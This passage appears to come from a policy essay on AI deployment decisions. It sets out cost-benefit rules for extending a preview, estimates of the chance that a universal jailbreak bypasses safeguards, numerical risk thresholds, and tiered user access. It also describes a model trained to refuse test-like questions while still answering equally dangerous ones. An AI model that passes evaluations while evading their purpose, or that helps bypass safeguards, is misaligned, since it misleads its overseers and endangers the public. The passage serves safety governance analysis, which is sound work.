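| Share who are malicious | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 25,000 | $40 million to $400 million |
| Chance of bypass | 0.1% to 100% | $10 million to $10 billion |
| Added harm per success | $2 million to $50 million | $20 million to $500 million |

The chance of bypass has by far the widest range here, because a single universal jailbreak posted online could let nearly every malicious user through. A lab also learns least about this factor from a preview with trusted firms. A lab with these figures should therefore spend its next month attacking the safeguards rather than recruiting more partners. For biological weapons, the added harm might be even more uncertain than the chance of bypass, and trials of how much the model helps people would then deserve priority.

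The figure for added harm has to be based on the attackers who succeed, who may differ greatly from the typical attacker. Suppose ten of the 1,000 malicious users are experts who each have a 50% chance of succeeding and would then do $100 million of damage. The other 990 each have a 0.5% chance and would do $1 million. About 1% of the whole group still succeeds, but the expected harm is about $505 million, nearly all of it from the experts. A lab that based its harm figure on the typical attacker would estimate $10 million.

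### When to stop waiting

Extending a preview delays the system's benefits, so a lab also needs a rule for when to stop testing. Ziosi and colleagues describe cost-benefit analysis as a prominent method for choosing between deploying a system, delaying it, restricting it and adding safeguards. Applied to a preview, this method implies that a lab should keep testing as long as the harm it expects to prevent exceeds the benefits lost by waiting.

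Suppose the lab will replace its model in six months whatever happens, and each user would gain 20 cents a month from using it instead of the older one. Withholding it from 100 million people then costs $20 million a month. A first month of attacking and repairing the safeguards would halve the chance that someone bypasses them, and a second month would reduce that chance by less.

| | Release now | Release after one month | Release after two months |
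|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of bypass | 1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Months on sale | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Expected harm | $50 million | $20.8 million | $13.3 million |
| Harm averted by the latest month | – | $29.2 million | $7.5 million |
| Benefit forgone in that month | – | $20 million | $20 million |

The lab should wait for the first month but not the second. If each success did $100 million of harm, the second month would avert $75 million and also be worthwhile. A month of waiting without repairs would avert only that month's harm, about $8.3 million, which is less than the benefit lost by waiting.

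The rule treats a dollar of harm to a hospital's patients as equal to a dollar of convenience for users, and many people would reject that. If harm to bystanders counted three times as much, the second month would avert the equivalent of $22.5 million in harm, and the lab should wait. Koessler and colleagues also warn against using a company's revenue to measure the benefit, since revenue may leave out benefits such as scientific advances.

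Uncertainty is a bigger problem. The rule would favour releasing immediately if the chance of bypass started below about 0.7% instead of at 1% and a month's work still halved it. No lab can currently measure the chance that precisely. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under this much uncertainty. They mention an alternative, *robust decision making*, in which planners test each option against many plausible futures. Releasing the model to 1% of users would probably do well on this test, because it limits the damage if the safeguards are worse than expected and provides some of the benefit if they are better.

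The rule is still useful because it makes a lab write down what it hopes to find or fix in another month of testing. If the lab can't name anything, it has no good reason to extend the preview, though it may have reason to change the tests.

### The case against fixed numbers

The main objection to a numerical threshold is that the risk estimates behind it are poor, so its precision can make guesswork look scientific. There have been few serious AI incidents to learn from. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about who the attackers are.

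Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already decide how much risk is acceptable every time they release a model. Without a stated limit, they make that decision implicitly and have a strong incentive to conclude afterwards that whatever risk they found was acceptable. A lab can show that its limit is provisional by setting a date to review it. If any change to the limit applies only to the next model, the lab can't adjust it to suit the one it is about to release. Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit limit also makes any later weakening visible.

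A lab whose model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions can train it to refuse questions like those in the test, but the model may still answer others that are just as dangerous. To make this harder, an outside evaluator could keep the questions secret and replace them for each model, while keeping the pass mark the same. Where a threshold depends on estimates, assessors could adjust their answers to produce the total they want. One remedy that Koessler and colleagues describe is to have different assessors estimate each step of a biological attack, so that no single assessor can easily control the total.

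Anthropic objects to fixed requirements because AI changes too fast, and its experience gives this some support. Its first policy required a full round of tests every three months, which led teams to prioritize frequent testing over better methods, so it changed the interval to six months. But this is a stronger argument against fixed test methods than against fixed limits, because a limit stated in deaths or dollars doesn't go out of date when a benchmark becomes too easy.

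Competition may be the hardest problem, because it can lead a lab to abandon a good threshold. OpenAI once said that it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that it had replaced this limit with its current rules, which make allowances for rivals' releases. xAI made an exception to its own criterion without such pressure. It argued that one coding model's MASK results were not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* noted that the criterion contained no exemption for coding models.

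A lab could keep the threshold and publish its reasons for each exception. Anthropic's Risk Reports already work partly like this, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* observes that they let the company signal that the industry's risk is too high even when the company itself proceeds. Each exception should also have an end date and a named person who approved it. This wouldn't stop a company determined to release a system, but outsiders could count the exceptions, and a lab that needed one for every release would have the wrong threshold or the wrong safeguards.

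Much of the remaining rigidity comes from applying one criterion to every user. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that the labs' policies say little about who may access dangerous capabilities, and proposes using the existing capability thresholds to assign users to tiers. xAI's 2026 framework similarly lets the company reserve some functions for trusted partners. With separate criteria, a lab could keep one limit on harm and derive from it a different requirement for each group of users.

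Suppose the limit is $20 million of expected harm a year and the other figures are the same as in the example above. The last column uses the rule of three to give the number of representative attackers who would all have to fail before the lab could be 95% confident that it had met the requirement.

| Who has access | Expected malicious users | Highest acceptable chance of bypass | Attackers who must all fail |
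|---|---|---|---|
| 20 vetted firms | 0.002 | 100% | None |
| 1 million members of the public | 10 | 20% | About 15 |
| 10 million | 100 | 2% | About 150 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 0.2% | About 1,500 |

A lab could meet the second requirement within weeks and open the system to a million people while it gathered evidence for the third. Recruiting 1,500 realistic attackers would be expensive, but a company about to serve 100 million people could perhaps afford it. The calculation assumes that each attacker works alone, so it no longer holds once one of them publishes a method that works for the rest. Each expansion would therefore also need a withdrawal criterion that requires the lab to fix a published jailbreak within a stated number of hours or return to the previous group of users.
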